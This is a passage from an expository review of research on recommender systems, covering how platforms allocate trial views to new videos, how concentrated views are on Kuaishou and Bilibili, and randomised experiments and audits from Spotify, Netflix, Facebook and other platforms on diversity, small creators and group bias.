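A surge in uploads makes trials less reliable. Zou and Xu modeled this after a wave of AI-made explainer videos in September 2026. Their team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video and now makes three to five a day. In their model, 5% of uploads are good at the start, and the platform has a fixed number of trial views for each of three stages. If uploads triple while the number of good videos stays the same, nearly all the videos that reach the top stage are still good. With ten times the uploads, only about 12% are good, and with a hundred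 times, about 0.1%.

Part of the decline comes from smaller trial groups, which make results noisier. But even with accurate trials, as the share of good uploads falls, so does the share of good videos among those that pass. Suppose a trial passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of uploads are good, 32% of those that pass are good. If 0.05% are good, less than 0.5% of those that pass are, because the mediocre videos that pass by luck far outnumber the good ones.

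A platform could instead keep the groups the same size, but if trials take up 10% of viewing time today, trials for ten times as many uploads would take up all of it. Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect accounts that already attract advertisers and to make entry harder for newcomers. It is uncertain how much uploads must grow to cut the share of good videos below half. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled one setting at a time, the answer ranged from about threefold to fortyfold.

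### Choosing which new Facebook Reels to try

Because trial impressions are scarce, it matters which new videos receive them. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for making that choice on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. In the paper, a video counts as a cold-start item until 10,000 users have seen it. About 1% of recommendations draw a like, so a typical video leaves this stage with around 100 likes. A video reaches those 10,000 users over a long exploratory period, not in a single test.

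When a user opens the feed, several programs each pick promising videos from a large batch. Meta pools their picks, and a ranking model scores the pool for that user. The ranking model would otherwise tend to favour videos with a track record, so Meta reserves a quota for new ("cold-start") videos. Jeon and colleagues do not give its size. The quota guarantees new videos some exposure as a group, but each one still has to compete for a share of it. Jeon and colleagues' method changes one of the programs that propose new videos.

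The existing program gave each new video a single score, an estimate of how the user would respond, and proposed the videos with the highest scores. A good video with a low score could therefore fall into the learning trap described earlier.

Jeon and colleagues replaced the single guess with Thompson sampling. For each request, the program randomly draws one plausible set of estimates and acts as if it were true. For example, it might estimate that 30% of viewers will watch an older video long enough to count as a success, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and that 25% will do so for a newer video, with a standard error of 8 points. A program that uses only the best guesses would always propose the older video. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, random draws put the newer one ahead 27% of the time. If further impressions confirm the 25% and shrink the error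 to 2 points, that share falls to about 1%. If they show that the true figure is 35%, the newer video moves ahead.

The difficulty is to get such draws from a large neural network, which normally produces one answer. An epinet is a small extra network that supplies the variation. The system first turns the video's features into a list of 128 numbers and the user's features into four such lists, one each for likes, shares, seconds viewed and a "watch score". A viewer who watches at least 20 seconds of a longer video, for instance, earns it a watch score of 1. The program then draws five random numbers, called *z*, and computes

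score = base(user, video) + epinet(user, video, *z*)

The base network predicts the watch score, and the epinet adjusts that prediction up or down depending on *z*. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network, so different values of *z* give different scores at the start. During training, the rest of the epinet adapts to cancel those differences where there is plenty of data. For unfamiliar combinations of user and video, the score still varies from one draw of *z* to the next. The program scores all candidates with the same *z*, proposes the one with the highest score, and is retrained every hour on the responses.

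For five days, Meta used the new method for about 12 million users and the old one for another 12 million. Likes per impression rose, especially for videos with few impressions, and more viewers watched to the end. Gains in the watch score, which the epinet was trained on, were less clear. New videos with the fewest impressions got much more exposure, some of it taken from new videos that had more, and total impressions rose by 17%.

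Exploration may not explain the whole increase in likes. The old method only multiplied the user's numbers by the video's, while the new one also added the base network, and better predictions could have raised likes without any random draws. Jeon and colleagues also divided users rather than videos between the two methods, so the test cannot show how widely a given video would have been shown if Meta had used the epinet for everyone. They grouped results by impression count, not by creator or topic. In principle, the epinet, like the extra exploration in Patterson's model, helps a pottery video that the system has underrated but not one that really draws a weaker response.

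Jeon and colleagues left the ranking model to future research. Other companies have since published different ways to allocate trial impressions, including Google's 2025 check and Pinterest's 2026 trial pool, both described earlier.

### Guessing appeal from the video itself

A good guess about a new item before its first impression reduces the number of trials a platform needs, but the models that Meehan tested, described earlier, pass older items' popularity on to new ones. For example, when one of these models, GoRec, was tested on Amazon electronics data, 50 of the 12,601 products that were new to it took 27.6% of all the places in users' top-20 lists, and 1,326 appeared in nobody's list.

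The bias comes from the size of the numbers that represent each item. In collaborative filtering, these numbers grow larger for popular items, which appear in training more often. Larger numbers produce a higher score for nearly every user, even those who prefer other kinds of items. GoRec learns which images and descriptions go with large numbers, then gives large numbers to new items with similar images and descriptions.

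Suppose the first number stands for comedy and the second for pottery, and a viewer who prefers pottery is at (0.6, 0.8). A new bowl video at (0.6, 0.8) matches this viewer exactly and scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A new comedy sketch resembles past hits, so the model puts it at (2, 0), and it scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The sketch ranks first, although nobody has watched it and this viewer prefers pottery.

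Meehan's remedy pulls each item's length, the overall size of its numbers, towards the average length:

new length = (old length + α × average length) / (1 + α)

With α = 1 and an average length of 1.2, the bowl video's length goes from 1 to 1.1 and the sketch's from 2 to 1.6. Their scores become 1.1 and 0.96, so the bowl video ranks first. On the electronics data, a correction of this kind cut the top 50 products' share of places from 27.6% to 13.6% and the number of products that appeared nowhere from 1,326 to 6. GoRec's accuracy fell by about 5% on the electronics data and hardly changed on the clothing and short-video datasets. The correction reduces accuracy only slightly because many of the overexposed items appealed to few people.

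Meehan also ran a much simpler method that scores a new item by how closely its content resembles the items in the user's own history. It doesn't use other people's responses, so it amounts to individual feedback. The table compares it with uncorrected GoRec on top-20 lists. Accuracy is higher when the items users chose appear near the top, and evenness is higher when recommendations are spread more equally across items.

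| New items from | GoRec: accuracy | GoRec: evenness | Own history: accuracy | Own history: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.064 | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.61 |
| Electronics | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.43 |
| Short videos | 0.056 | 0.32 | 0.057 | 0.53 |

The method based on each user's own history spread exposure far more evenly than GoRec and was at least as accurate. With lists of 50 items, GoRec became more accurate on electronics and short videos, so the method's accuracy advantage holds mainly for the top places, which also matter most for exposure. The data include no disfavoured category, and the method could still give pottery little exposure if few users had pottery in their histories.

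*Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (Dzhoha, Mirylenka and colleagues, 2025) describes how the online fashion retailer Zalando added short videos to its shopping app. Zalando began with a newest-first feed to collect data, then trained a conventional model on users' responses. In a live test, the model raised engagement only modestly, concentrated views heavily on popular videos and favoured short ones, so Zalando did not adopt it.

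The replacement used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical form. Zalando averages the CLIP representations of a sample of a video's frames. It represents each user by the products they recently looked at or bought, with more weight on the latest, and recommends the videos that match best. The system can therefore score a video before anyone has watched it. In the live test, the number of videos that users watched at least halfway rose by 50%, with a confidence interval from 22% to 78%. Popularity skew was significantly lower than with the conventional model, though Dzhoha and colleagues do not report by how much.

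GoRec and Zalando's system both use a new video's content to evaluate it. GoRec is designed to reproduce a collaborative filter's numbers, including the effect of popularity, while Zalando's system compares the content directly with the user's history. Zalando adjusted CLIP using shoppers' behaviour in its main catalogue, so popularity may still have some influence on its results. People browsing for clothes may also behave differently from people scrolling for entertainment.

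### How views are divided on Kuaishou and Bilibili

As a result of these procedures, views on a large platform are distributed very unequally. In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two Chinese platforms: Kuaishou, which plays short videos one after another, and Bilibili, where videos are longer and users typically click to choose them. For videos uploaded from 29 July to 12 August 2024, they counted the views each received in its first seven days.

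| | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Videos counted | 248.2 million | 4.7 million |
| Gini coefficient of views | 0.977 | 0.959 |
| Share of views going to the top 0.01% of videos | 22.7% | 6.8% |
| Share of views going to the top 0.1% | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Share of views going to the bottom 80% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Videos with ten views or fewer | 36.1% | 15.9% |
| Median length | 18 seconds | 59 seconds |

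The two Gini coefficients are close, but the top 0.1% of videos get twice as large a share of views on Kuaishou. When views are this concentrated, the Gini coefficient cannot vary much, so the shares are more informative.

Chen and colleagues left out videos that nobody watched, so their data cannot show what share of uploads received any views. The omission barely affects the Gini coefficient. If a tenth of Kuaishou's uploads had received no views, including them would raise it only from 0.977 to 0.979. But the difference between a few views and none may matter a good deal to the creators concerned.

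Inequality in views among videos can differ from inequality among creators. Views of the same creator's videos varied more on Kuaishou than on Bilibili. Creators whose typical video ranked in the lower half were also more likely to have a video in the top 5% on Kuaishou. Chen and colleagues conclude that Kuaishou is fairer to ordinary creators, but their evidence does not fully support this. They do not report a Gini coefficient among creators, and a video in the top 5% may still have a small audience when the top 0.1% of videos get most of the views. Some of the variation also comes from comparing videos by rank. When over a third of videos have ten views or fewer, a few extra views can move a video past millions of others.

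Categories also fared differently on the two platforms. Gaming made up 8.3% of Kuaishou's videos and 8.8% of its views, so the average gaming video got slightly more views than the average video. On Bilibili, gaming made up 27.5% of videos but only 19.1% of views. View counts combine the number of impressions each category received with the share that drew a response, so these figures don't show whether Bilibili amplifies a weaker response to gaming.

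These figures also cannot show whether individual or population feedback caused the concentration, because the simulations described earlier produced Gini coefficients of 0.95 or more under both a popularity feed and a personalised collaborative filter. The platform that Zhang and colleagues simulated, which mixes personalised recommendations with staged exposure, had a Gini of about 0.95 for views.

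The platforms also differ in ways unrelated to how they use feedback. Kuaishou had over 50 times as many uploads in the sample, and its videos were shorter and more often about daily life. View counts are not directly comparable, because Kuaishou starts videos automatically while Bilibili viewers usually have to click first. Videos also differ in quality and in how many followers their creators have. Recommendations account for about 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou, which shows that its algorithm matters, but not which part of it matters. A platform can isolate the effect of extra exposure by giving it to randomly chosen creators, so that only chance determines who receives it.

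## Randomised experiments on platforms and in the laboratory

In a randomised experiment, a platform assigns people to groups by chance, changes something for one group and compares the results. The groups are alike on average in every other way, so a large, consistent difference between them comes from the change.

A platform can randomise viewers or creators. Randomising viewers, as Meta did to test the epinet, shows how a new rule affects what people watch, but not how far a new upload would have spread if the whole platform had switched. Randomising creators shows how extra exposure affects those who receive it, but because creators compete for the same recommendation slots, some of that exposure may be taken from the comparison group.

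### Personalised podcasts against popular ones

In April 2019, Spotify tested two ways of recommending podcasts to subscribers who had never played one on its app. For two weeks, 852,937 people in 17 countries saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of their home screen. For about half of them, a model chose the ten based on their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country.

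Holtz, Carterette and colleagues found in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) that the personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The whole increase came from a rise in the share of people who played at least one podcast, from 4.8% to 6.5%. People who would have played a podcast anyway did not play more.

Listeners played a narrower range of podcast categories on average. Holtz and colleagues measured this range with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who plays podcasts from only one category and 0.69 for someone who divides their plays evenly between two. Average entropy among people who played any podcast fell by 11.5%, from about 0.62 to 0.55. Listeners also became less alike, as an index of how far each person's mix of categories lay from the average mix rose by 6%.

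In a fuller, later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues also found that new follows among the 200 most-followed podcasts were less concentrated with the personalised lists (a Gini coefficient of 0.450) than with the popularity lists (0.588). The popularity lists recommended the same ten podcasts to everyone in a demographic group, while the personalised lists varied with people's taste in music.

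Neither list was a pure case of individual or population feedback. The model could connect music with podcasts only by learning from other people's choices, and the popularity lists differed by age, gender and country. A single list for all of Spotify would probably have concentrated follows even more. Spotify chose both sets of recommendations before the trial and did not update them, so the results provide no evidence about newly launched podcasts. Most of the effects faded quickly once the trial ended.

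By contrast, when Lee and Hosanagar introduced a recommender in an earlier experiment, each customer's purchases stayed about as varied or became more so, while sales as a whole became less varied. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in algorithm, setting and measurement. The baseline may also matter, because replacing a list of hits with personalised recommendations can easily spread attention across more items, whereas adding recommendations where there were none may steer people towards the same few products.

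### An improving recommender against a frozen one

Netflix has since tested the effects of improving an already personalised recommender. For 60 days from February 2025, it kept the recommender unchanged for one group of subscribers and gave another group every update it released. The updates included new ranking models and different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. None of them targeted titles by popularity. The experiment covered 8,559,252 subscribers. The results are in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all of whom worked at Netflix at the time.

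They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all titles. Ten equally popular titles would give an index of 0.1, and one title with all the plays would give 1. The updates lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The most-played 5% of titles lost share, nearly all of it to the middle 45%, and the least-played half hardly gained.

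Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so the wider spread did not discourage viewers. They also finished more titles, although the average title they started suited them about as well as before. These changes are small, but they reflect only two months of updates. The number of days on which people played something rose by 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues estimate that this gain is about 5% of what Netflix would lose by going back to matrix factorisation.

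### Why better prediction can reduce concentration

A recommender with little information about a viewer's taste does best to suggest something that most people like. Aridor and colleagues describe this with a model in which a title's value to a viewer is its general popularity plus that viewer's own liking for it. The platform knows the popularity but gets only a noisy signal of the personal liking, so it discounts the signal:

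score = popularity + *w* × signal, where *w* = α / (1 + α)

This version assumes that personal liking has a variance of 1 across viewers. The precision of the signal, α, is the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data on the title. The value of *w* ranges from 0 with no precision, when every viewer gets the most popular title, to 1 with perfect precision, when everyone gets their favourite.

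Suppose a viewer would enjoy a niche film most, a moderately popular pottery series almost as much and a hit comedy less. The series has ten times as much data as the film, and an update triples the precision of the signals for both. To leave out luck, suppose also that each signal happens to match how much the viewer would actually enjoy the item.

| Title | Popularity | Personal liking | True value | Score before update | Score after update |
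|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit comedy | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pottery series | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Niche film | −1.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.76 | −0.40 |

Before the update, α is 1 for the series, so the platform halves its signal and recommends the comedy. Afterwards α is 3, *w* is 0.75 and the series comes first. The film is the viewer's real favourite, but its α rises only from 0.1 to 0.3, so its score is still far too low for the platform to recommend it. This is why the gains went to the middle of the catalogue. The platform was already recommending the hits to their fans, and the least popular titles had too little data and too few fans for better inference to make much difference.

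In this model, the pattern depends on how good the recommender is. With a very advanced one, moderately popular titles would have little left to gain, and the least popular ones would start to benefit.

The result also depends on viewers having different favourites. Better prediction moves each title's share of exposure towards the share of viewers who like it best. As in the earlier calculation, it can therefore help a category under split disfavour, where some viewers still like it best, and remove it under uniform disfavour, where none do. The Netflix experiment did not separate these cases.

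### Why Netflix is a poor guide to open upload

Netflix selects every title in its catalogue, including the least-watched half, whereas anyone can post to a short-video platform. On Kuaishou, as noted earlier, many uploads get hardly any views. If extra precision did almost nothing for Netflix's less popular titles, it would probably do even less for an upload with three views.

Aridor and colleagues expect their result to hold in other markets, including social media, where the middle titles generate enough data for better technology to use. A newly uploaded video has no such data, so it depends on the cold-start methods described earlier, such as quotas for new items.

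They did not report new titles separately. Titles joined and left the catalogue during the trial, so they sorted titles by the plays each received in those 60 days. A successful new release therefore counted as a hit and a failed one as part of the least-played half. The results do not show whether the updates made it easier for new titles to succeed.

### Feeds without individual histories

Spotify and Netflix changed how well their recommenders used personal data. An Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, stopped using individual histories altogether for some of them. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, calls the platform TipTop to keep its identity secret.

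TipTop normally ranks posts with a form of matrix factorisation, which represents each user by a profile of learned numbers. From February 2023 until the end of the year, it replaced the profiles of 2 million users with random ones, drawn anew each day from a region around the average user's profile. Over a month, each of these users therefore saw roughly what the average user would see, whatever their own tastes. Another 6 million users kept their normal feeds.

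Kalra studied how this affected exposure to toxic posts, particularly those attacking India's Muslim minority. A Google tool scored the text of each post, and posts above a set score counted as toxic. The analysis covered 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, divided into fifths by how much of their feed had been toxic before the trial.

| Share of toxic posts before the trial | Toxic posts seen in a month, normal feed | Toxic posts seen in a month, random profile |
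|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 10 | 13 |
| All users | 19 | 14 |
| Highest fifth | 38 | 19 |

Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% on average. It halved for the users who had seen the most and rose by about three posts a month for those who had seen the fewest. The normal feed had learned which users responded to such posts. The random profiles did not contain this information, so everyone's feed moved towards the average, which caused both changes.

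Other kinds of post, such as religious and romantic ones, also became more evenly spread among users. This would be a loss for a harmless minority interest. In the earlier example of split disfavour, pottery impressions given to users at random get just over a quarter as many responses as the same number given to the fifth of users who are interested.

Users also spent 35% less time on the platform when the feed no longer matched their tastes, down from nearly seven hours a month to about four and a half. Those who had seen the most toxic posts cut their viewing the most, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other apps. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw, so shares of toxic posts fell by 20% on average, less than the 27% drop in views of them.

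TipTop changed the feed for only 1% of its users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. Kalra did not measure how individual posts or creators fared. The trial also left some population feedback in place, because TipTop still described each post with numbers learned from everyone's responses. As a result, new uploads did not all have the same chance of appearing in the random feed.

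### A popularity ranking that groups share or keep separate

A platform can rank items by their popularity within groups of users, which falls between one ranking for everyone and a separate feed for each person. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with news articles, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Each list contained ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. Participants, all US residents, stated their position on the topic, clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it.

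Every click added points to the article, and articles with more points moved up for the next reader. The system kept a ranking for left, centre and right readers, and the points it added to each were

points = (1 + η*h*) × *m*

Here *h* is 1 if the reader liked or shared the article and 0 otherwise, and η is the bonus for a like or share. The value of *m* is 1 in the ranking for the reader's own group and 1 − λ in the other two. A higher λ therefore makes each ranking depend more on its own group's clicks. When λ is 0, all three rankings are identical. When λ is 0.25, a left reader's click without a like or share adds 1 point to the left ranking and 0.75 points to each of the other two. When λ is 1, each ranking counts only its own group's clicks.

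A preliminary experiment showed 432 people articles in random order. They clicked on an article about 9% more often than on the one directly below it, so the top article was about twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. They preferred articles that matched their own views. Readers with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

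In the main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as they clicked. Half the rankings had λ and η at 0, so everyone shared a list based on clicks alone. The other half had λ at 1 and η at 100, so each group had its own list and a liked or shared article gained 101 times as many points as one that readers only clicked. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list. The last row is a simple average of the three group rankings.

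| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left readers' list | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Centre readers' list | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right readers' list | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Average of the three | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

With one list, centre articles rose close to the top and extreme-right articles sank for everybody, including the readers who wanted them. With separate lists, extreme-right articles ranked highest among right readers and lowest among left readers. Averaged over the three lists, the gap between the best and worst placed kinds of article shrank from 5.3 places to 2.0, but each group's own list became more one-sided. Left and right readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly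 in place of centre articles. Spotify's trial also found less concentration overall and a narrower range for each person.

D'Ignazi and colleagues present the shift towards extreme articles as a harm, and for political news it may well be. Separate lists for each group raise whatever that group responds to, and a bonus for likes and shares favours the group's keenest members. The same mechanism would raise a craft video among people who like crafts.

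The experiment changed λ and η together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In simulations with the measured reader behaviour, both settings made clicks more extreme and more polarised, and separate lists had the stronger effect on polarisation. The evidence from human participants is also limited, despite there being 1,534 of them, because clicks within one ranking influence each other and there were only three rankings for each combination of topic and settings. All ten articles entered together with no points, so the experiment did not test whether an article added later could overtake an established one.

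### Viewers with fewer small creators in their feeds

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports two trials that, unlike these experiments, examined creators. Both took place on a large Asian short-video platform in 2022. The paper defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of the platform's creators.

The December trial randomised 13.6 million viewers. For a third of them, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool available to its recommender. Over eleven days, these viewers watched 0.33% longer than the others, or about 19 extra seconds daily for someone who spends 95 minutes a day on the app.

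Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to quality. Viewers watched small creators' videos nearly to the end 15.7% of the time, compared with 36.0% for other creators. This rate measures how viewers responded, not how good the videos were, and the platform probably matches small creators' videos to viewers less well because it has less data on them.

The most active viewers, who made up under 2% of viewers but accounted for 42% of all watch time, did not share the gain. The difference in effect between them and other viewers is statistically clear. Hu and colleagues conclude that removing small creators' videos reduced the most active viewers' watch time, but the estimated loss is only about 0.1% and about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. These viewers also watched slightly fewer categories of video when small creators were scarcer.

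This pattern partly resembles split disfavour. Most viewers respond less to small creators, but a minority that does much of the watching seems to value them more. A rule that removes small creators' videos for everyone does not account for that difference.

### Extra traffic for small creators

The trial in March randomised 960,401 small creators. For half of them, the platform gave their videos more weight in its ranking for two weeks.

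| Outcome | Change with extra weight |
|---|---|
| Exposure to viewers | +266% |
| Videos uploaded | +5.9% |
| Days with an upload | +2.9% |
| Creator's own replies to comments, per video | +37% |
| New followers | +290% |
| Likes and comments per view | no clear change |

More exposure led creators to make more videos, and viewers liked and commented on them at about the same rate as before. This supports the assumption, central to the profit-seeking platform model described earlier, that creators work harder for attention. But output rose little compared with exposure. If the relationship is steady, each doubling of exposure produces about 3% more videos.

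The boost had a far larger effect on follower gains. The boosted creators had 3.7 times the exposure of the others and gained 3.9 times as many followers, so the extra impressions brought in followers at about the usual rate. The follower figure is imprecise because a few creators gained enormous numbers. The true gain could plausibly be less than half the estimate or 50% above it. Even so, the extra viewers do not seem to have been much less interested than the usual ones.

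Hu and colleagues report that the boost worked best for the 0.83% of small creators who were already relatively popular. This is true in absolute terms, since those creators added about seven times as many videos each as the rest, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they gained around a third of all the extra followers. But they already uploaded so much that their output rose by only about 3%, compared with about 6% for the rest. A platform that wants the most extra videos per boosted creator would choose the popular ones, while one that wants newcomers to keep uploading has reason to spread the boost more widely.

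Only 19% of the creators uploaded anything during the trial, so the average includes many inactive accounts. Hu and colleagues counted new uploads but did not report how many impressions each received, or how people posting their first video responded. They grouped creators by audience size, so it is unclear how creators of different genders or ethnic groups fared.

A platform could not repeat the result for all creators at once. The boosted creators were a small fraction of the total, so their extra impressions took little exposure from others. Small creators are 99% of all creators, so raising their exposure by 266% would take a large amount of viewing time from the other 1%. This might be possible if larger creators receive most of the impressions, but viewers would notice.

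### Fewer stars and more uploads

In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues describe a trial on another video platform, which they call Platform V, that measured how recommending popular creators less often affects viewing and uploading. The platform has over 380 million daily users, many of whom both watch and post. In January 2021, it chose a random 15% of its most-followed creators and, for eight days, stopped recommending their videos to a tenth of its users. Another tenth was the comparison group. Recommendations to the first group were still personalised, but the typical creator recommended had about a quarter fewer followers than in the comparison group.

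Zeng and colleagues had data on 100,000 of these users, all of whom had recently watched and uploaded videos. Those who saw fewer stars watched for 1.34% less time and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their follower counts did not change. Their new videos drew about as many likes, comments and shares over the next two years as the comparison group's.

There are two likely explanations. People who watch less have more time to make videos. They may also feel more confident when the creators they see resemble them. Zeng and colleagues could not separate these effects, because the trial changed both at once. In their model of users' choices, the appeal of making a video depends on the ratio

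followers of recommended creators / own followers

Uploading becomes less attractive as the ratio of other creators' followers to one's own rises. For someone with 100 followers who mostly sees creators with 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, and recommending creators with a quarter fewer followers lowers it to 750. For someone with 10,000 followers, it falls only from 10 to 7.5. If the model is right, seeing stars discourages newcomers the most. But the ratio is an assumption about how people compare themselves with others, and the trial did not test it separately.

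Both platforms found that viewers watch for longer when more of the videos they see come from established creators. The resulting loss of uploads from small creators is harder to estimate, because no trial has tested the effect of taking exposure away. If losing exposure discourages small creators as much as gaining it encourages them, and if removing half of their videos from every viewer's pool also halves their exposure, their output would fall by about 3% and watch time would rise by 0.33%.

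On Platform V, showing fewer stars benefits the platform if it values a 1% rise in uploads at least half as much as a 1% rise in watch time. Users like those in the sample account for about 90% of uploads but only 30% of watch time. Showing fewer stars only to these users would reduce total watch time by about 0.4% and increase total uploads by about 2.4%. Zeng and colleagues also used their model to find the best level of creator popularity to recommend to different groups of users. For several groups, it was lower than the level the platform used.

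More uploads do not necessarily benefit each uploader. If total viewing stays the same, a 2.4% increase in videos reduces average views per video by about 2.3%. In Zou and Xu's model, described earlier, a surge in uploads puts the same pressure on trial audiences. The creators in the March trial gained because the platform gave them more impressions, whereas the users of Platform V made more videos without gaining followers.

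## Measurements of bias against groups and topics in real feeds

A platform can randomise its own feed, but outside researchers usually have to study the feed as they find it. In an algorithm audit, they record what a feed shows and check whether some groups of creators or topics fare worse than others. If women's pottery videos get half as many impressions as men's, the cause may be bias in the feed, bias among viewers, or better videos by the men, so auditors need a way to compare items of equal quality.

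The cleanest way to measure bias against a group is to use identical items and change only the name on them. Economists have done this with job applications, sending employers the same résumé under names that suggest different races. Researchers rarely control what people post on a real platform, so instead of identical items they use substitutes such as viewers' ratings, posts that happen to share the same text, or an item's later success. How far a result can be trusted depends mostly on how good the substitute is.

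### Hurried choices as training data

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from the gap between what people choose and what they would want on reflection. Psychologists have found that people rely more on stereotypes when they decide quickly, and people scrolling through a feed mostly decide quickly. A recommender that learns from their clicks may therefore learn a stronger prejudice than they would endorse. In the paper's model, the chance that a user clicks on a post is

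P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *bg*)))

Here *u* is how much the user wants to see the post, and *g* is 1 if the author is from a different group than the user (the out-group) and 0 otherwise. The strength of the bias, *b*, is larger when the user is hurried. If *u* = 1 for both an own-group post and an out-group post, the user clicks on the own-group post 73% of the time. The user clicks on the out-group post 71% of the time if *b* is 0.1, and 65% if *b* is 0.4. A feed that ranks by clicks will put the out-group post lower in both cases, and much lower if it learned from hurried users.

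Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a real review under a randomly chosen name that signalled race and gender, so films recommended by someone of a participant's own race or gender were, on average, as good as the others. Half the participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Participants picked films recommended by someone of their own race or gender more often than other films, by about 1 percentage point when unhurried and about 3 points when hurried, compared with a base rate of roughly 18%.

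The researchers then trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The model trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the other model ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the difference in people's choices. Their preference for their own group was small, statistically insignificant and no larger under time pressure. Yet the models trained on these choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher with hurried data and 1.9 places higher with unhurried data. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages away most of the other reasons people have for choosing a film, so a small group effect makes up a larger part of what it can predict. This is a plausible way for a model to amplify bias, but a model trained on a few hundred people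 also picks up chance differences between groups and reproduces them in its predictions. The second experiment therefore can't establish that these men had a hidden bias. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration with the same title, describes a planned rerun with 1,600 white men but listed no results when last updated in July 2025.

A third experiment measured how a biased ranking affects later choices. White men in a hurry chose from films listed either in random order or in the order produced by a model trained on the second experiment's hurried choices. They favoured their own group by 0.8 points with the random order and by 4.3 points with the model's. People choose mostly from the top of a list, so the ranking added to any bias they already had.

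### Facebook posts from people of another race or religion

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. For News Feed, 662 users in the US shared their screens on a video call while research staff recorded the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each post's author. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each person's post, from 1 to 7, and the study used these ratings as a proxy for quality.

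Among posts with equal ratings, News Feed put those by people of the user's own race 1.2 places higher in a list of 60. That shift is small, but ratings had a small effect too. A post ranked only 1.7 places higher when the user's desire to see it was one standard deviation stronger, so sharing the user's race moved a post about as far as a 0.7 standard deviation increase in that desire. Participants rated own-group and out-group posts almost identically on average, so the feed was not simply following their stated preferences.

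In India, the researchers repeated the audit with 200 users and compared Hindus with Muslims. The own-group advantage was 1.1 places. The feed lowered posts by Muslims for Hindu users and posts by Hindus for Muslim users.

This reversal makes the audits the clearest evidence that individual feedback can let a user's own prejudice affect which posts they see. A single popularity count could push Muslims' posts down for everyone, but not down for Hindus and up for Muslims. The ranking must use something about the viewer, most likely their past clicks. Someone who wants to see a friend's posts but habitually scrolls past them a little faster can unintentionally lead the algorithm to show fewer of them. Agan and colleagues point out that, because such models pool data across users, one person's bias can also spread to the feed of someone who doesn't share it.

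Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in friend suggestions, which they audited with 436 of the US users. The estimate slightly favoured the out-group, and the margin of error ruled out an own-group advantage larger than 0.19 places. The Indian estimate was about a fifth of a place, with a wider margin of error. They attribute the contrast with News Feed to differences in how people add friends and react to posts. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents reported putting more thought and time into adding a friend than into reacting to a post.

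The algorithms differ in other ways, though. Friend suggestions may depend more on mutual friends than on anything like a click. Participants rated suggested friends by familiarity, not by how much they wanted to befriend them, so the two audits controlled for different things. This difference probably matters little, because own-group and out-group suggestions had nearly the same average position even before adjusting for familiarity (30.4 and 30.3). A more serious limit is that both audits covered only the first 60 items, so they could not detect a bias that kept people off the list altogether.

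Another possible explanation is that people have closer ties to friends of their own race, with more shared contacts and past conversations. A feed that favours close friends would then rank own-group posts higher even if users reacted to every post without prejudice, as happened to minority researchers in Akpinar and Fazelpour's simulation. Agan and colleagues found that the gap remained among posts from non-relatives, but they did not rule out closer friendship in general. They also did not alter the feed. A trial that did, like Kalra's, which replaced users' profiles with random ones, could show how much of the gap comes from individual histories.

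If hurried clicks cause the bias, a platform could correct for them. Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users about how much they want to see particular posts, then predicting which posts get fewer clicks than those ratings would imply. The platform would rank such posts higher, without needing to know anyone's race. If it has no ratings, it could compare quick responses, such as lingering on a post, with slower ones, such as writing a comment, and treat the difference as a sign of bias. The researchers did not test either method on a real feed.

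### Dislikes that other viewers can see

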